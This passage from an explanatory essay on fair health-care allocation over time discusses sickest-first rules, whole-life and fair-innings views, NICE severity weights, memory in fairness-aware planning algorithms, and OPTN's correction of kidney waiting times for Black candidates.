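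The poverty gap, which measures how far people fall below the poverty line, was smaller under the poorest-first programme for the first eight to ten years. After that it was smaller under the other programme, because fewer households had become poor and each poor household could receive more. In Wu and colleagues' result, by contrast, giving priority to the worst-off does worse at first but better later. The conditions for that result do not hold in the Kenyan model, because the budget is too small to lift everyone out of poverty and a quarter of households can never escape it.

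The agency in this simulation knows every household's ability, assets and losses, which no real agency does. A clinic would have to know which patients are about to pass a point of no return and which have already passed it. If it wrongly puts patients in the second group, it abandons people whom treatment could have saved.

For patients who still respond to treatment, the case for treating the sickest first depends mainly on whether health declines faster as patients get sicker. A and B lose one point a month however healthy they are, so under the formula, treating the sickest first has no advantage in total health. The theorem fits much better for a patient whose frailty leads to falls, infections and further frailty. To tell these cases apart, a clinic needs to know how untreated patients fare at different stages of illness, and it rarely has records of that.

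### When the criterion depends on the result

Wu and colleagues compare rules by a fixed measure of success, but medical guidelines sometimes change the measure. Hospitals usually give considerable priority to the sickest, whereas New York State's 2015 guidelines make saving the most lives the main goal if ventilators run short in a flu pandemic. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) study the case where the priority given to the worst-off depends on the level of welfare.

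The paper opens with an example of one ventilator and two patients. The numbers here come from a later illustration, in which the weaker patient has a 10% chance of survival, the stronger has a 50% chance, and a ventilator doubles either chance. Suppose the hospital maximises average survival in a crisis, which it defines as welfare below 0.4, and maximises the lowest survival chance in normal times.

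| Ventilator goes to | Survival chances | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger patient | 0.1 and 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Weaker patient | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

Whether the hospital declares a crisis or normal times, the resulting welfare contradicts the declaration. If it declares a crisis, it treats the stronger patient and welfare is 0.55, which is too high for a crisis. If it declares normal times, it treats the weaker patient and welfare is 0.2, which is low enough to count as a crisis.

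Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by replacing the sudden switch with a gradual one. In their simplest version, the weight on the worst-off patient equals the level of welfare *v* itself:

*v* = (1 − *v*) × average + *v* × lowest, which gives *v* = average / (1 + average − lowest).

Treating the stronger patient scores 0.38 and treating the weaker one scores 0.30, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator.

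With many patients, the same formula makes the order of treatment depend on the share who are weaker. If there are ventilators for half the patients, the hospital should treat the weaker ones first as long as they make up less than 18.75% of the total. If there are ventilators for only a fifth, the limit drops to 15%. Whenever weaker patients outnumber the ventilators, the hospital should treat the stronger ones first.

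That last result depends largely on using the lowest survival chance. As long as one weaker patient goes without a ventilator, the lowest chance stays at 10%, so the formula adds nothing extra for helping the others. A different measure of fairness need not change which patients come first when supplies run short. Nash welfare, the product of everyone's survival chances, doubles whichever patient gets the ventilator, so it ranks the choices equally at any level of scarcity. A score that gives more weight to the worst-off than Nash welfare does, but still counts every patient, would put the weaker ones first throughout.

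Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite criterion, in which priority for the worst-off grows as welfare falls. They suggest it could describe vaccination in a pandemic, where the most vulnerable people come first while immunity is low and efficiency matters more later. Their mathematics allows both criteria, so a health service still has to decide which suits a crisis.

The two-patient example and the tipping point concern a single allocation. If a hospital used the crisis criterion every month for patients who deteriorate without treatment, it could prolong the crisis, because treating the strongest first would leave the others to get worse and could keep welfare low enough for the criterion to stay in force. If Wu and colleagues' survival condition held, treating the sickest first or even using a lottery could lift everyone out of the crisis.

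## Whole lives, present need or future loss

A sickest-first rule compares patients by their health today. It would treat someone who fell ill last week before someone slightly less ill who has been unwell for thirty years. Whether that is fair depends on the period over which we compare people, a question the philosopher Dennis McKerlie raised in *Equality and Time* (1989). There are three main answers:

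- On the whole-life view, the worse-off person is whoever has the worse life from birth to death, counting past health and the health they can expect.
- On the momentary view, it is whoever is worse off at a particular time.
- On the forward-looking view, it is whoever has the worse future, whatever came before.

### Two lives in opposite order

Suppose E and F are born on the same day and both live to 80. E has 0.9 QALYs a year until age 40 and 0.3 a year afterwards, while F has 0.3 a year until 40 and 0.9 afterwards. Each life totals 48 QALYs. When they are 39, a clinic has one treatment that would give either of them the same small gain.

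| View | What it compares at 39 | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-life | E 48, F 48 | Neither |
| Momentary | E 0.9, F 0.3 | F |
| Forward-looking | E 12.9, F 36.3 | E |

Philosophers have used similar cases against the whole-life view. *Equality, Priority, and Time* (Kappel, 1997) quotes one from Larry Temkin, in which a healthy, rich and much-loved man lives alongside a sick and bereaved beggar for forty years, and then they change places. McKerlie imagines a city block where the young live well and the old are crammed into poor retirement homes. Every resident passes through both stages, so their whole lives are equal, but McKerlie still thinks the arrangement is unjust.

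Davies (2018), in *Health(care) and the Temporal Subject*, compares two people with unequal lifetime totals. Adali has 0.2 QALYs a year until 40 and 0.8 a year for the next 40 years, a total of 40. Bilal has 1 a year until 40 and 0.1 a year for the next 40 years, a total of 44. On the whole-life view, Adali has the stronger claim to treatment at 40, although Bilal faces forty years of extreme ill health. Davies argues only that Bilal has some claim to priority, which Adali's claim might still outweigh. The example is convincing only if both would gain equally from treatment. But Adali could gain at most 8 QALYs and Bilal up to 36, so someone who holds the whole-life view could still favour Bilal because of the larger gain.

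One can object to these cases without having to accept equality at every moment. Davies points out that such equality would require two patients who both need painful operations to have them at the same time, so that neither is ever worse off than the other. Kappel concludes that the cases support priority for the worse off instead. Davies prefers a health threshold that gives anyone who falls below it, even briefly, a much stronger claim.

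Norman Daniels defends a whole-life approach by appealing to prudence. In Davies's account, Daniels asks how people would spread a limited amount of health care over their own lives if they didn't know their age. They might accept less care in old age in return for more when young, since that would improve their chance of growing old. Critics reply that people planning this way might leave almost nothing for the ages they are least likely to reach. Daniels also tells them to assume that they will live through every stage of life, which leaves out the problems of people with incurable illnesses who die young.

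One reply is that a prudent person would never leave any stage of life without enough to live decently. Davies doubts this, because some people would knowingly accept a miserable old age in exchange for a better youth. If everyone should have a decent minimum at every age, the reason must include fairness at each time, not just prudence.

In *Justice Across Ages*, Bidadanure (2023) combines fair shares over whole lives with equal standing at every moment. Two flatmates can fairly take turns doing all the cleaning, but taking turns dominating each other would still be unfair. The requirement of equal standing explains what is wrong with the city block, where the old are isolated and neglected. It explains less about Bilal, whose problem is extreme ill health rather than low status.

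### An old patient in pain

Suppose an 80-year-old has had 76 QALYs so far and has two years left, each worth 0.4 QALYs because of severe pain. A 25-year-old has had 25 QALYs and has a mild illness that will keep their health at 0.9 until they die at 75. Pain relief would raise the older patient's health to 0.9 for both remaining years. A drug would restore the younger patient to full health for ten years. Each treatment adds one QALY, and the clinic can afford only one.

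Without treatment, the older patient's life will total 76.8 QALYs and the younger patient's 70, so the whole-life view favours treating the younger patient's mild illness. The momentary and forward-looking views both favour relieving the older patient's pain, the latter because the older patient has 0.8 QALYs to come and the younger has 45. But comparing futures this way would give almost any old person priority over almost any young one, however healthy they both were. Health economists therefore usually compare each patient's future with what is normal for their age.

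McKerlie's *Priority and Time* (1997) gives a narrower reason to relieve the pain, that reducing suffering is especially valuable when the suffering is intense. This gives the older patient a strong claim to pain relief but not to other benefits. It also means that a single dose of painkiller should go to the patient in the most pain, even if someone else's life is going worse overall. Davies suggests that matching the momentary view to pain relief and the whole-life view to extending life is less simple than it first seems.

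Unlike a sickest-first rule, McKerlie's momentary view gives priority to the worst times in people's lives, whether those times are now or later. If a clinic could save its last dose for a patient who will be in agony next week, this view would favour saving it over relieving someone's milder pain today.

### The fair innings argument

The best-known whole-life argument in health policy comes from the economist Alan Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*. It can be set out in five steps:

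1. Fairness in health care concerns the health people end up with, not the care they receive or the way decisions are made.
2. We should judge people's health over their whole lives.
3. Everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, traditionally "three score years and ten".
4. People who fall short of it have been cheated, and people who exceed it are living on borrowed time.
5. A health gain should therefore count for more if it goes to someone who would otherwise fall short.

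A dislike of inequality in lifetime health points to weights that fall gradually, rather than the cut-off suggested by the third step, where a year of life would lose value as soon as someone reached 70. Dolan and Tsuchiya (2012), in *It is the lifetime that matters*, estimated such weights from the preferences of the British public. An extra healthy year for someone who would otherwise die at 60 was worth more than twice as much as one for someone who would otherwise die at 70. If the weight were exactly two, a service should give an extra year to 100 people in the first group rather than to 199 people in the second.

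An obvious objection to the fair innings rule is that it discriminates against the old. Defenders can reply that everyone has higher priority when young and loses it with age, so the rule treats people alike over their lives. That reply works only for people who live under the rule all their lives. Someone who is 75 when a health service adopts it gets low priority now without ever having had high priority. If the normal span is measured in QALYs, priority also depends on past health as well as age, so a 75-year-old who has been ill for decades may not have had a fair innings.

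Fair innings would also favour men over women, because men usually die younger. However, Tsuchiya and Dolan's respondents were less keen to close that gap in lifespan than one between social classes.

Neglect of present suffering is a harder problem because it follows directly from the second step. The 80-year-old in pain has had a fair innings, so relieving that pain would count for less than curing the 25-year-old's mild illness. A health service could avoid this by applying fair innings only to treatments that extend life, but many treatments both extend life and relieve suffering.

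The main rival view gives extra weight to patients who are more severely ill, whatever their age. *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?* traces the evidence for it to surveys in the 1990s, beginning with Erik Nord's work in Norway. A 2014 review by Nord and Johansen found that people valued a gain for someone more severely ill, on average, two or three times as much as the same gain for someone less ill. But the estimates ranged from less than one to more than 100 times, according to *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* (Hayes, Radu and colleagues, 2024). People evidently care about severity, but the estimates vary too widely to settle how much weight it should have.

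### Measuring future loss

Several countries now measure severity by how much future health an illness takes away. If *Q*ₕ is the number of QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect, and *Q*꜀ is the number that patients with the illness can expect under current care, then

absolute shortfall = *Q*ₕ − *Q*꜀, and proportional shortfall = (*Q*ₕ − *Q*꜀) / *Q*ₕ.

The two measures can rank patients differently:

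| | QALYs expected without the illness | QALYs expected with it | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older patient | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Younger patient | 40 | 25 | 15 | 37.5% |

Norway has informally used absolute shortfall, which counts the younger patient as worse off. A proposal there would let the health service pay up to three times as much per QALY for the most severe illnesses. The older patient is worse off under proportional shortfall, which the Netherlands uses. It will pay up to €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 per QALY as the shortfall rises, and in principle nothing if the shortfall is below 10%.

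Absolute shortfall tends to favour the young, who have more health to lose. Proportional shortfall corrects for this, but *Severity and death* questions whether it measures anything that matters. If people normally live to 80, a 40-year-old who will die at 50 and a 70-year-old who will die at 72½ both lose three-quarters of their remaining years. The measure treats the two cases as equally severe, although the first person loses 30 years and the second 7½. The article asks readers to imagine both deaths as possible futures for the same person, which makes it hard to see them as equally bad.

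### NICE's severity weights

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. Since 2022, NICE has used both measures, multiplying the QALYs a treatment adds by the higher of the two measures' weights.

| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 85% | below 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
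| 1.7 | at least 95% | at least 18 |

These weights and cut-offs were still in force in September 2026, when NICE's decision support unit updated its guide to the calculation, Wailoo (2024), *Technical Support Document 23*. That April, NICE (2026) had raised the amount it normally accepts per QALY to between £25,000 and £35,000. A treatment that costs £50,000 per QALY is above this range at a weight of 1. It is still above the range at a weight of 1.2, when it costs about £41,700 per weighted QALY, but within it at 1.7, when it costs about £29,400.

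NICE discounts future QALYs by 3.5% a year before it applies the cut-offs, so the younger patient in the shortfall example may not qualify for a weight of 1.2. Without discounting, both patients would qualify, the older through proportional shortfall and the younger through absolute shortfall. If the younger patient would have had 40 years in full health, those years are worth 22.1 discounted QALYs. Dying 15 years early would lose 5.0 of them. Living all 40 years at 62.5% of full health would lose 8.3, because more of the loss comes early. Both losses are well below the cut-off of 12, so the weight is 1.

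The older patient keeps the weight of 1.2. Ten years in full health are worth 8.6 discounted QALYs, so if the illness leaves only one year, the patient loses 88% of them.

The absolute cut-offs are almost irrelevant for many older patients. In an example from Wailoo, people aged 62 without the illness could expect 11.96 discounted QALYs, so even immediate death would not have reached the cut-off of 12. In August 2026 NICE adopted a new way of valuing quality of life, which raises that figure to 12.69. Patients of this age could now lose 12, but only by losing almost 95% of their future health, and the proportional measure already gives a loss that large a weight of 1.2.

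The comparison with the general population can also make an illness look more severe than it is. Poorer people die younger on average. Wailoo notes that if a disease mostly affects them, the calculation counts some of the years they lose to other causes as lost to the disease. Someone who wants to reduce inequalities in lifetime health might welcome that error, but among poor patients, it would help only those with such a disease.

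NICE's measure starts when patients become eligible for the treatment, and Wailoo states that it leaves out their past health. Suppose Adali and Bilal reach 40 in a population that can expect another 40 years in full health. Bilal will lose 19.9 discounted QALYs and gets a weight of 1.7, while Adali will lose 4.4 and gets a weight of 1. Adali's first forty years, at 0.2 QALYs a year, don't affect the weight, although they are why Adali's whole life is worse than Bilal's.

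### Which view does the public hold?

According to a 2024 board paper, NICE designed its severity weights to have the same overall cost as an earlier rule that favoured treatments at the end of life. It did not derive them directly from public opinion. In research funded by the drug industry's trade association, Hayes and colleagues asked 990 people in England and Wales to choose between treating 100 patients who would lose 20% of their future health and 100 who would lose more. The researchers then increased the number of patients in the group each person had not chosen, until that person found the two groups equally deserving. If 150 less severely ill patients balanced 100 more severely ill ones, the severity weight was 1.5.

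| Share of future health lost | 30% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median weight in the survey | 1.13 | 1.56 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| NICE's weight, from proportional shortfall alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Respondents started to give substantial priority at much lower levels of severity than NICE does. Their answers weren't entirely consistent, since 60% agreed that the health service should be willing to spend more on severely ill patients but 65% agreed that its goal should be to produce as much health as possible. In the sample, 61% had been through higher education, compared with 34% in the census. Everyone considered the most severe illness first, which may have influenced their later answers.

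All the patients in these choices were 45, and respondents learned nothing about the patients' past health. If two people have had equally good lives so far, the one who loses more future health also has the worse life overall. The survey therefore supports giving priority to severe illness but can't show whether people were thinking about patients' futures or their whole lives.

Dolan and Tsuchiya tested this more directly in *Health priorities and public preferences* (2005) by asking 100 people to rank groups of patients who differed in age, past health, and the length and quality of life they could expect without treatment. Respondents always chose 40-year-olds over 60-year-olds. Past health had a significant effect in one of two questions, while expected length and quality of life had no significant effect in either. This favours the whole-life view over the forward-looking one, but people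 who cared consistently about lifetime health should have counted past illness in both questions. Some may simply have preferred to help the young. With only 100 respondents, the study could also have missed a modest concern for future health.

*Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports a similar order from earlier studies, with public preferences closest to fair innings, then proportional shortfall, then current severity. A larger study commissioned by NICE and the health department may provide better evidence. Its main phase began in January 2026, and NICE expects a final report by the end of 2027 (*Questions from the public*, 2026).

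### When treatment changes who is worst off

Each view can give different results when a health service applies it repeatedly. Kappel notes that if we always do most for whoever has the worst future, our aims keep changing. NICE's weights can change in this way because they depend on current care. Suppose patients with an illness can expect 1 QALY instead of the 10 they could expect without it, spread evenly over the same years, and a new drug raises this to 3. Their proportional shortfall falls from 90% to 70%, so the next drug for the same illness gets a weight of 1 instead of 1.2. This is reasonable if the weights are meant to direct help to whoever now has most to lose. But it means the order in which companies develop two drugs can determine which of them the health service buys.

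The weights can also favour late treatment over prevention. Suppose one drug stops a moderate illness from getting worse and adds 3 QALYs per patient. Another drug at the same price treats the illness once it is severe and adds 2 QALYs. With weights of 1 and 1.7, they score 3 and 3.4, so the late treatment looks like better value although it produces less health. After a public dialogue on severity, NICE recommended exploring whether the weights could apply to treatments that prevent illnesses from becoming severe, but planned no immediate change.

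A forward-looking rule can even create inequality between people whose lives would otherwise be equal. Suppose a clinic can improve either E's or F's health by 0.05 QALYs each year, with no lasting effect. E and F tie in the first year, but from their first birthday onwards E has less future health than F, because E's healthier years come first. The rule therefore gives E every treatment after the first year. If E also gets the first treatment, E ends with 52 QALYs and F with 48. A momentary rule would treat F until age 40 and E afterwards, so both would end with 50. A whole-life rule would also bring both to 50, by alternating treatment between them.

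The momentary rule does well here because E and F each have a long period as the sicker patient. It can fail someone who is never the sickest. Suppose G's health stays at 0.5 every month, while H and I alternate between 0.4 and 1, so that one of them is always worse off than G. A momentary rule would treat H or I every month and never G, although G has the worst life of the three. A whole-life rule would put G first, but the clinic would need to keep a fairness memory to follow it, because in any month G is healthier than the patient at 0.4.

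## When fairness is checked and what must be remembered

How much a clinic's fairness memory must hold depends on what the clinic compares and on which dates. Alamdari and colleagues combine these choices in a "fairness scheme", which has three parts:

- a status measure, whose values can depend on everything that has happened so far;
- a formula that combines those values, across people and across dates, into one score;
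- a filter that picks the check dates.

One way to score an allocation rule is to average the scores of all the histories it could produce, weighted by their probability. Lotteries score badly under this method. If one coin toss decides whether A or B gets all four treatments, each patient gets two on average, but the gap between them is four in every possible history, so the average gap is also four.

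### Choosing the check dates

In the plan that splits 80,000 vaccine doses by supplying one country for two months and then the other, the first country is ahead by 20,000 doses after one month, 40,000 after two, 20,000 after three and none after four. The gap averages 20,000 doses across the four monthly checks, and is 40,000 if only the worst date counts. The plan that supplies both countries every month has no gap on any date, but it takes eight shipments instead of four.

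Fairness checks don't have to follow the calendar. Alamdari and colleagues, for example, suggest checking after every million doses. Here, a check after every 40,000 doses would catch the first plan at its most unequal.

For A and B, the dates can change which plan looks fairer. The table uses the gap in their current health.

| Plan | Gap after months 1, 2, 3, 4 | Final gap | Average, two-monthly checks | Average, monthly checks |
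|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest-first | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Alternating from A | 7, 4, 6, 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Alternating from B | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

Alternation starting with A looks fairer than alternation starting with B if the clinic checks every two months, but its average gap is twice as large if the clinic checks monthly. When A starts, the two-monthly checks always come just after B's turn and record the plan's smallest gaps, whereas when B starts, they always come just after A's turn and record the largest. A clinic that knew the check dates in advance could improve its result just by changing the order of treatment.

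Checking fairness too often can make a test impossible to pass. With one treatment a month, A and B cannot have had equal numbers of treatments after an odd number of months, so every possible plan would fail a monthly test of equal treatment counts. Monthly checks make more sense for health, because a month of severe illness is bad for the patient even if the gap in health later closes.

### Combining people first or dates first

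A scheme that checks fairness on several dates also needs an order of calculation. It can calculate a fairness score for each date and then average the scores, or it can calculate each person's total or average across the dates and then compare people.

Suppose two patients both stay at health 5 under one plan. Under a second plan, one is at 9 and the other at 3 for a month, and they swap the next month. If the clinic takes the lowest health on each date and averages over dates, the first plan scores 5 and the second 3. If it averages each patient's health over time and then takes the lowest, the first plan scores 5 and the second 6. Averaging over time first lets a patient's good month make up for a bad one, as whole-life comparisons do.

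Alamdari and colleagues give a formula of this second kind. It adds up how far each person's status is above or below the group's average on each date, then penalises large totals. Whether opposite imbalances cancel out depends on how status is measured. If status is the number of doses received that month, the first country is 10,000 above average for two months and 10,000 below for two, so its total is zero. If status is the number of doses received so far, the first country is never below average, and its total is 40,000. A dose that arrives in the first month is counted at all four checks, but one that arrives in the last month is counted only once. Repeatedly checking a running total gives early doses more weight, even if nobody intended it.

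### Why the current state may not be enough

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the planner needs to know only the current state. But in the doughnut shop, the current state includes who is at the counter but not who has already eaten, so a server who wants to be fair also has to know the history.

The same can happen with health. In the version of the A and B example where untreated patients randomly lose two points, one point or nothing, two different histories can end in the same place after two months:

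- The clinic treats A twice. A reaches 10 and stays there, while B is lucky, loses nothing and stays at 4.
- The clinic treats A and then B. A reaches 10 and is lucky in the second month, while B falls to 2 and recovers to 4.

In both cases A is at 10 and B is at 4. If the clinic wants to equalise treatments, it owes B two treatments after the first history and none after the second, but it can't tell from the patients' health alone which history occurred.

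Alamdari and colleagues solve this by adding a memory to the state. The memory needs a set of possible values, a starting value and an update rule. For A and B, it could be the number of treatments A has had minus the number B has had. It starts at 0, rises by 1 when A gets a treatment and falls by 1 when B does. The two histories now end in different states, (10, 4, 2) and (10, 4, 0).

Once the state contains everything needed to score the current date, a planner can use that score as the reward in an ordinary Markov decision process. Standard methods then find the best rule if the scheme combines people first and then adds up the scores over time. If checks take place every three months, the state must also include a counter that cycles through 0, 1 and 2.

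Remembering the difference in the number of treatments A and B have received makes the problem larger. Over twelve months, that difference can take 25 values, from −12 to 12, so the 121 pairs of health states become as many as 3,025 combinations of health states and treatment difference.

COVAX used a memory of this kind. Alamdari and colleagues note that it aimed for countries to progress at the same rate and that its algorithm accounted for what each had already received.

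### What a finite memory can hold

Alamdari and colleagues also prove which status measures a finite memory can support when the history has no length limit. The measure must have a finite number of possible values. For each value, a machine with a fixed number of internal settings must be able to read the history one step at a time and determine whether it leads to that value. The planner can then run these machines side by side and use their combined settings as the memory. Conversely, any finite memory that works is itself a machine of this kind.

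Applied to some possible measures, the theorem gives these results:

| Status measure | What the planner must remember | Is a finite memory enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Current health | Nothing extra | Yes |
| Whether each person has ever had treatment | One yes or no per person | Yes |
| Treatments in the last 12 months | The last 12 decisions | Yes |
| Total treatments so far | A running total | Only if the history has a maximum length |
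| Whether A and B have had equally many treatments | The difference between them | Only if the history has a maximum length |

The last measure is either yes or no, but the difference that determines it can grow without limit. This rarely matters in practice. A clinic that gives one treatment a month for fifty years needs to count only to 600, and Alamdari and colleagues accept that a planner can often store running totals easily. Following a fair rule can also take less memory than measuring fairness. For example, a clinic that alternates between A and B only has to remember whom it treated last.

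Memory is a bigger problem for a program that learns by trial and error, because it has to learn what to do for every value the memory can take. Alamdari and colleagues designed a method that learns more from each experience. When the program gives someone a doughnut, it also calculates what the result would have been if the customers had already received different numbers of doughnuts. It can do this because the exact rule for updating the memory is known. Over 100 steps in the simulated shop, this method achieved higher Nash welfare than learning programs that had a memory but didn't make these extra calculations.

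They also tested it on a simulated bank with four borrowers in two groups. A borrower's chance of repaying rises by 0.1 after a repaid loan and falls by 0.1 after a default. This is closer to health allocation than the doughnut example is, because the bank's decisions change the borrowers. But they measured each group's status by the number of loans it received, so a bank could score well while its loans damaged one group's credit.

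### Letting the past fade

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, by Ashwin Kumar and William Yeoh, proposes a memory that fades. In each period, the planner multiplies a person's stored total *Z* by a factor δ between 0 and 1 and then adds the new benefit *u*:

*Z*(now) = δ *Z*(before) + *u*.

If δ is 1, the planner remembers everything, and if it is 0, only the present counts. For any δ below 1, the total has a limit. Suppose no single benefit is larger than *u*_max. If the old total is at most *u*_max / (1 − δ), the new one is at most

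δ *u*_max / (1 − δ) + *u*_max = *u*_max / (1 − δ).

The first total is the first benefit, which is below the limit, so no later total can exceed the limit. The half-life *h* is the number of periods after which a past benefit counts half as much as a new one, so δ^*h* = ½ and *h* = ln(½) / ln(δ).

| δ | Half-life in periods | Limit, with at most one treatment per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 |
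| 0.99 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 |

If a period is one month, the weight of a treatment halves in under seven months when δ is 0.9 and in almost six years when δ is 0.99.

A total between 0 and 10 can still take infinitely many values, so the planner has to round it to keep the memory finite. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 leaves about 100 values per person, however long the history. Each rounding error is at most 0.05 and also fades over time, so at a δ of 0.9 the errors never add up to more than 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, or half a treatment.

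Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten simulated people who shared two resources per step. Each person's need was a random number between 0 and 1, except that two advantaged people always had needs between 0.8 and 1. Whoever received a resource gained an amount equal to their need. A learning program trained for a million steps, with its reward weighted 90% on fairness and 10% on total gains. Each episode lasted between 100 and 10,000 steps, and they repeated each test ten times.

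Without memory, the program kept choosing the two advantaged people. With full memory, it learned to share fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than with no memory. Programs with fading memories could still learn fair rules in the longest episodes. A δ of 0.9 was enough when the goal was Nash welfare, but raising the minimum took 0.99. The researchers measured inequality using everyone's undiscounted totals, so the fading memories did better even on the measure that full memory was meant to improve.

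This doesn't show that full memory makes fair allocation impossible. Kumar and Yeoh note in an appendix that some of the weaker programs seemed to be catching up towards the end of training, so full memory may only slow learning down. A million steps also contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, so the program had far fewer complete histories to learn from when episodes were long. Simply giving the resources to the two people with the lowest totals would keep the totals close together without any training. The experiment tested only one way of finding a fair rule, and a hospital database can store far more history than this program could learn to use.

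Their other argument for fading concerns newcomers. Suppose a clinic treats its only patient every month for ten months, and then a second patient joins. With full memory, the newcomer gets the next ten treatments. With a δ of 0.9, the newcomer gets five before the first patient has another turn. Kumar and Yeoh think full memory could be unfair to the first patient, whose earlier treatments took nothing from anyone. But in health care, the newcomer may have been ill and untreated for those ten months, in which case letting them catch up seems less unfair.

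### When health carries its own memory

Both papers add a memory to states that carry little information about the past. Kumar and Yeoh, for instance, draw new needs at random at every step. Neither paper works out when current health would already contain the memory a planner needs.

The clinic needs no history if the status measure is current health and the scheme adds up a separate score for each date. The scores for past dates are fixed, and under the Markov assumption, future health depends only on present health and future decisions. The best plan from now on therefore depends on present health, and perhaps on how many months are left, but not on how patients reached their present health.

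This fails if the scheme combines dates in another way, such as judging a plan by its largest monthly gap. The clinic then has to remember the largest gap so far. If alternation starting with A has already produced a gap of 7, a later gap of 6 doesn't change the score, but it would if the largest earlier gap were 2. The argument also requires a health state that includes everything relevant to future illness. A single number may omit, for instance, that a patient's infection has become resistant to the usual drug.

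If status is cumulative, current health is not enough to judge fairness, as the two histories that ended at 10 and 4 show. The same problem arises when status is measured by total QALYs so far, because two people who are equally healthy today can have very different totals.

Between these cases, health may preserve part of the record. If A and B had no health ceiling or risk of death, and chance played no part, a patient's health after *t* months would be their starting health, minus *t*, plus 3 for each treatment. Anyone who knew their starting health and the number of months could work out how many treatments they had received. For example, B started at 4 and is at 6 after four months of alternation, which is possible only with two treatments. Chance makes this count less certain, and the ceiling can make different counts indistinguishable, since A can be at 10 after three months with either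 two treatments or three.

In Simonetto and Notarnicola's model of community funding, current welfare serves as a fading record of past funding. Their equation for next year's welfare, *a x* + *b u*, has the same form as Kumar and Yeoh's, with *a* as the fading factor and each year's funding multiplied by *b*. If a community keeps two-thirds of its welfare each year, the effect of past funding halves every 1.7 years. Once the effect of the starting point had worn off, a funder that wanted the past to fade at exactly that rate could use current welfare as its only record. It would need a separate record to remember for longer.

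### Does a fading memory forgive lasting harm?

If a clinic wrongly refused someone treatment five years ago, a monthly δ of 0.9 leaves that refusal with only 0.2% of its original weight, even if the patient never recovered. A δ of 0.99 leaves it with 55%. Fading also rewards delay, because a clinic that owes a patient four extra treatments can more than halve the debt by treating everyone equally for seven months when δ is 0.9.

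Kumar and Yeoh defend fading partly with psychological research in which people give less weight to distant events and become more willing to forgive. But an institution that harmed people isn't entitled to disregard the harm just because people often forgive. Kumar and Yeoh also say that full memory is especially relevant to long-term health care and education funding, where correcting past inequalities is crucial.

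A better reply is that the clinic can track lasting harm through the patient's health. If missed treatments left B permanently weaker, B's health state will still be low after the memory of those treatments has faded, and a rule based on current health will still give B priority. This reply doesn't cover harms that leave no trace in the health state, such as past years of pain or a lost place in a queue, so a service needs a permanent record of those.

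### Giving back lost waiting time

Some American kidney patients lost places on the transplant waiting list because of how laboratories estimated their kidney function. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national list, gives candidates priority partly for the time they have waited. For adults, that time starts once they have registered and their estimated kidney function is 20 or lower, or when they begin regular dialysis, whichever is earlier (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*).

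For years, some equations raised Black patients' estimated kidney function, by about 16 to 18% according to ConsultantLive. A Black patient who would otherwise have had an estimate of 18 instead got about 21 and earned no waiting time before dialysis. OPTN banned these equations from its system in July 2022. The ban corrected new estimates but not the waiting times already on record, so a Black candidate could still rank behind someone with the same kidney function whose waiting time had started on the right date.

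OPTN then corrected candidates' recorded waiting times as well. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that from January 2023, hospitals had a year to review their lists and give Black candidates the waiting time they would have had with a race-neutral estimate. Howell reports that OPTN had completed 6,103 corrections by 5 July 2023. The median correction added 1.7 years, and a quarter added more than 2.8 years. By then, 506 of the candidates with corrections had received a transplant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 21,000 candidates had received corrections in a study that ran to June 2025, again with a median of 1.7 years.

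OPTN did not discount old losses. The largest award in the first six months was 16.4 years. If OPTN had applied a monthly δ of 0.99, the earliest month of that wait would have counted 14% as much as a recent one.

Official figures suggest access improved, but they don't isolate the effect of the correction. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared people who joined the list in the year before the July 2022 ban with those who joined in the year after. The table shows their chance of receiving a kidney from a deceased donor within a year.

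| Candidates | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.71% | 26.91% | +3.20 |
| Asian | 18.01% | 21.26% | +3.25 |
| White | 20.57% | 21.75% | +1.18 |
| Hispanic | 23.03% | 23.89% | +0.86 |

Asian candidates gained as much as Black candidates, although the waiting-time correction didn't apply to them, so something else must also have changed. The correction began halfway through the second year, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of the ban. Death rates on the waiting list fell for every group, and Li cautions that the fall among Black candidates may not be due to the policy.

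A later study gives better evidence because it compared transplant rates by race before and after the correction began. It linked the correction to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, according to Mass General Brigham, where some of the researchers work.

The correction depends on old test results. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, suggests that hospitals might search their own records, outside laboratories and dialysis centres. Patients who received the least care may have had too few blood tests to prove when their kidneys failed, so they could get the least credit. Hospitals must now assess every new candidate, and OPTN (2025) gave them until 11 September 2026 to tell everyone registered since January 2024 whether they qualified.

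Extra waiting time also can't undo the dialysis that some patients needed in the meantime. Li reports that in the two years after the ban, 85% of Black recipients had started dialysis before their transplant, compared with 88.5% in the two years before it.

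## How the horizon and discounting decide who is favoured

OPTN's correction gave patients credit for time they had already lost. A health service also has to decide how far ahead to look, because the treatment that does the most good this year may do less good over ten years. Planners can treat the future in four main ways:

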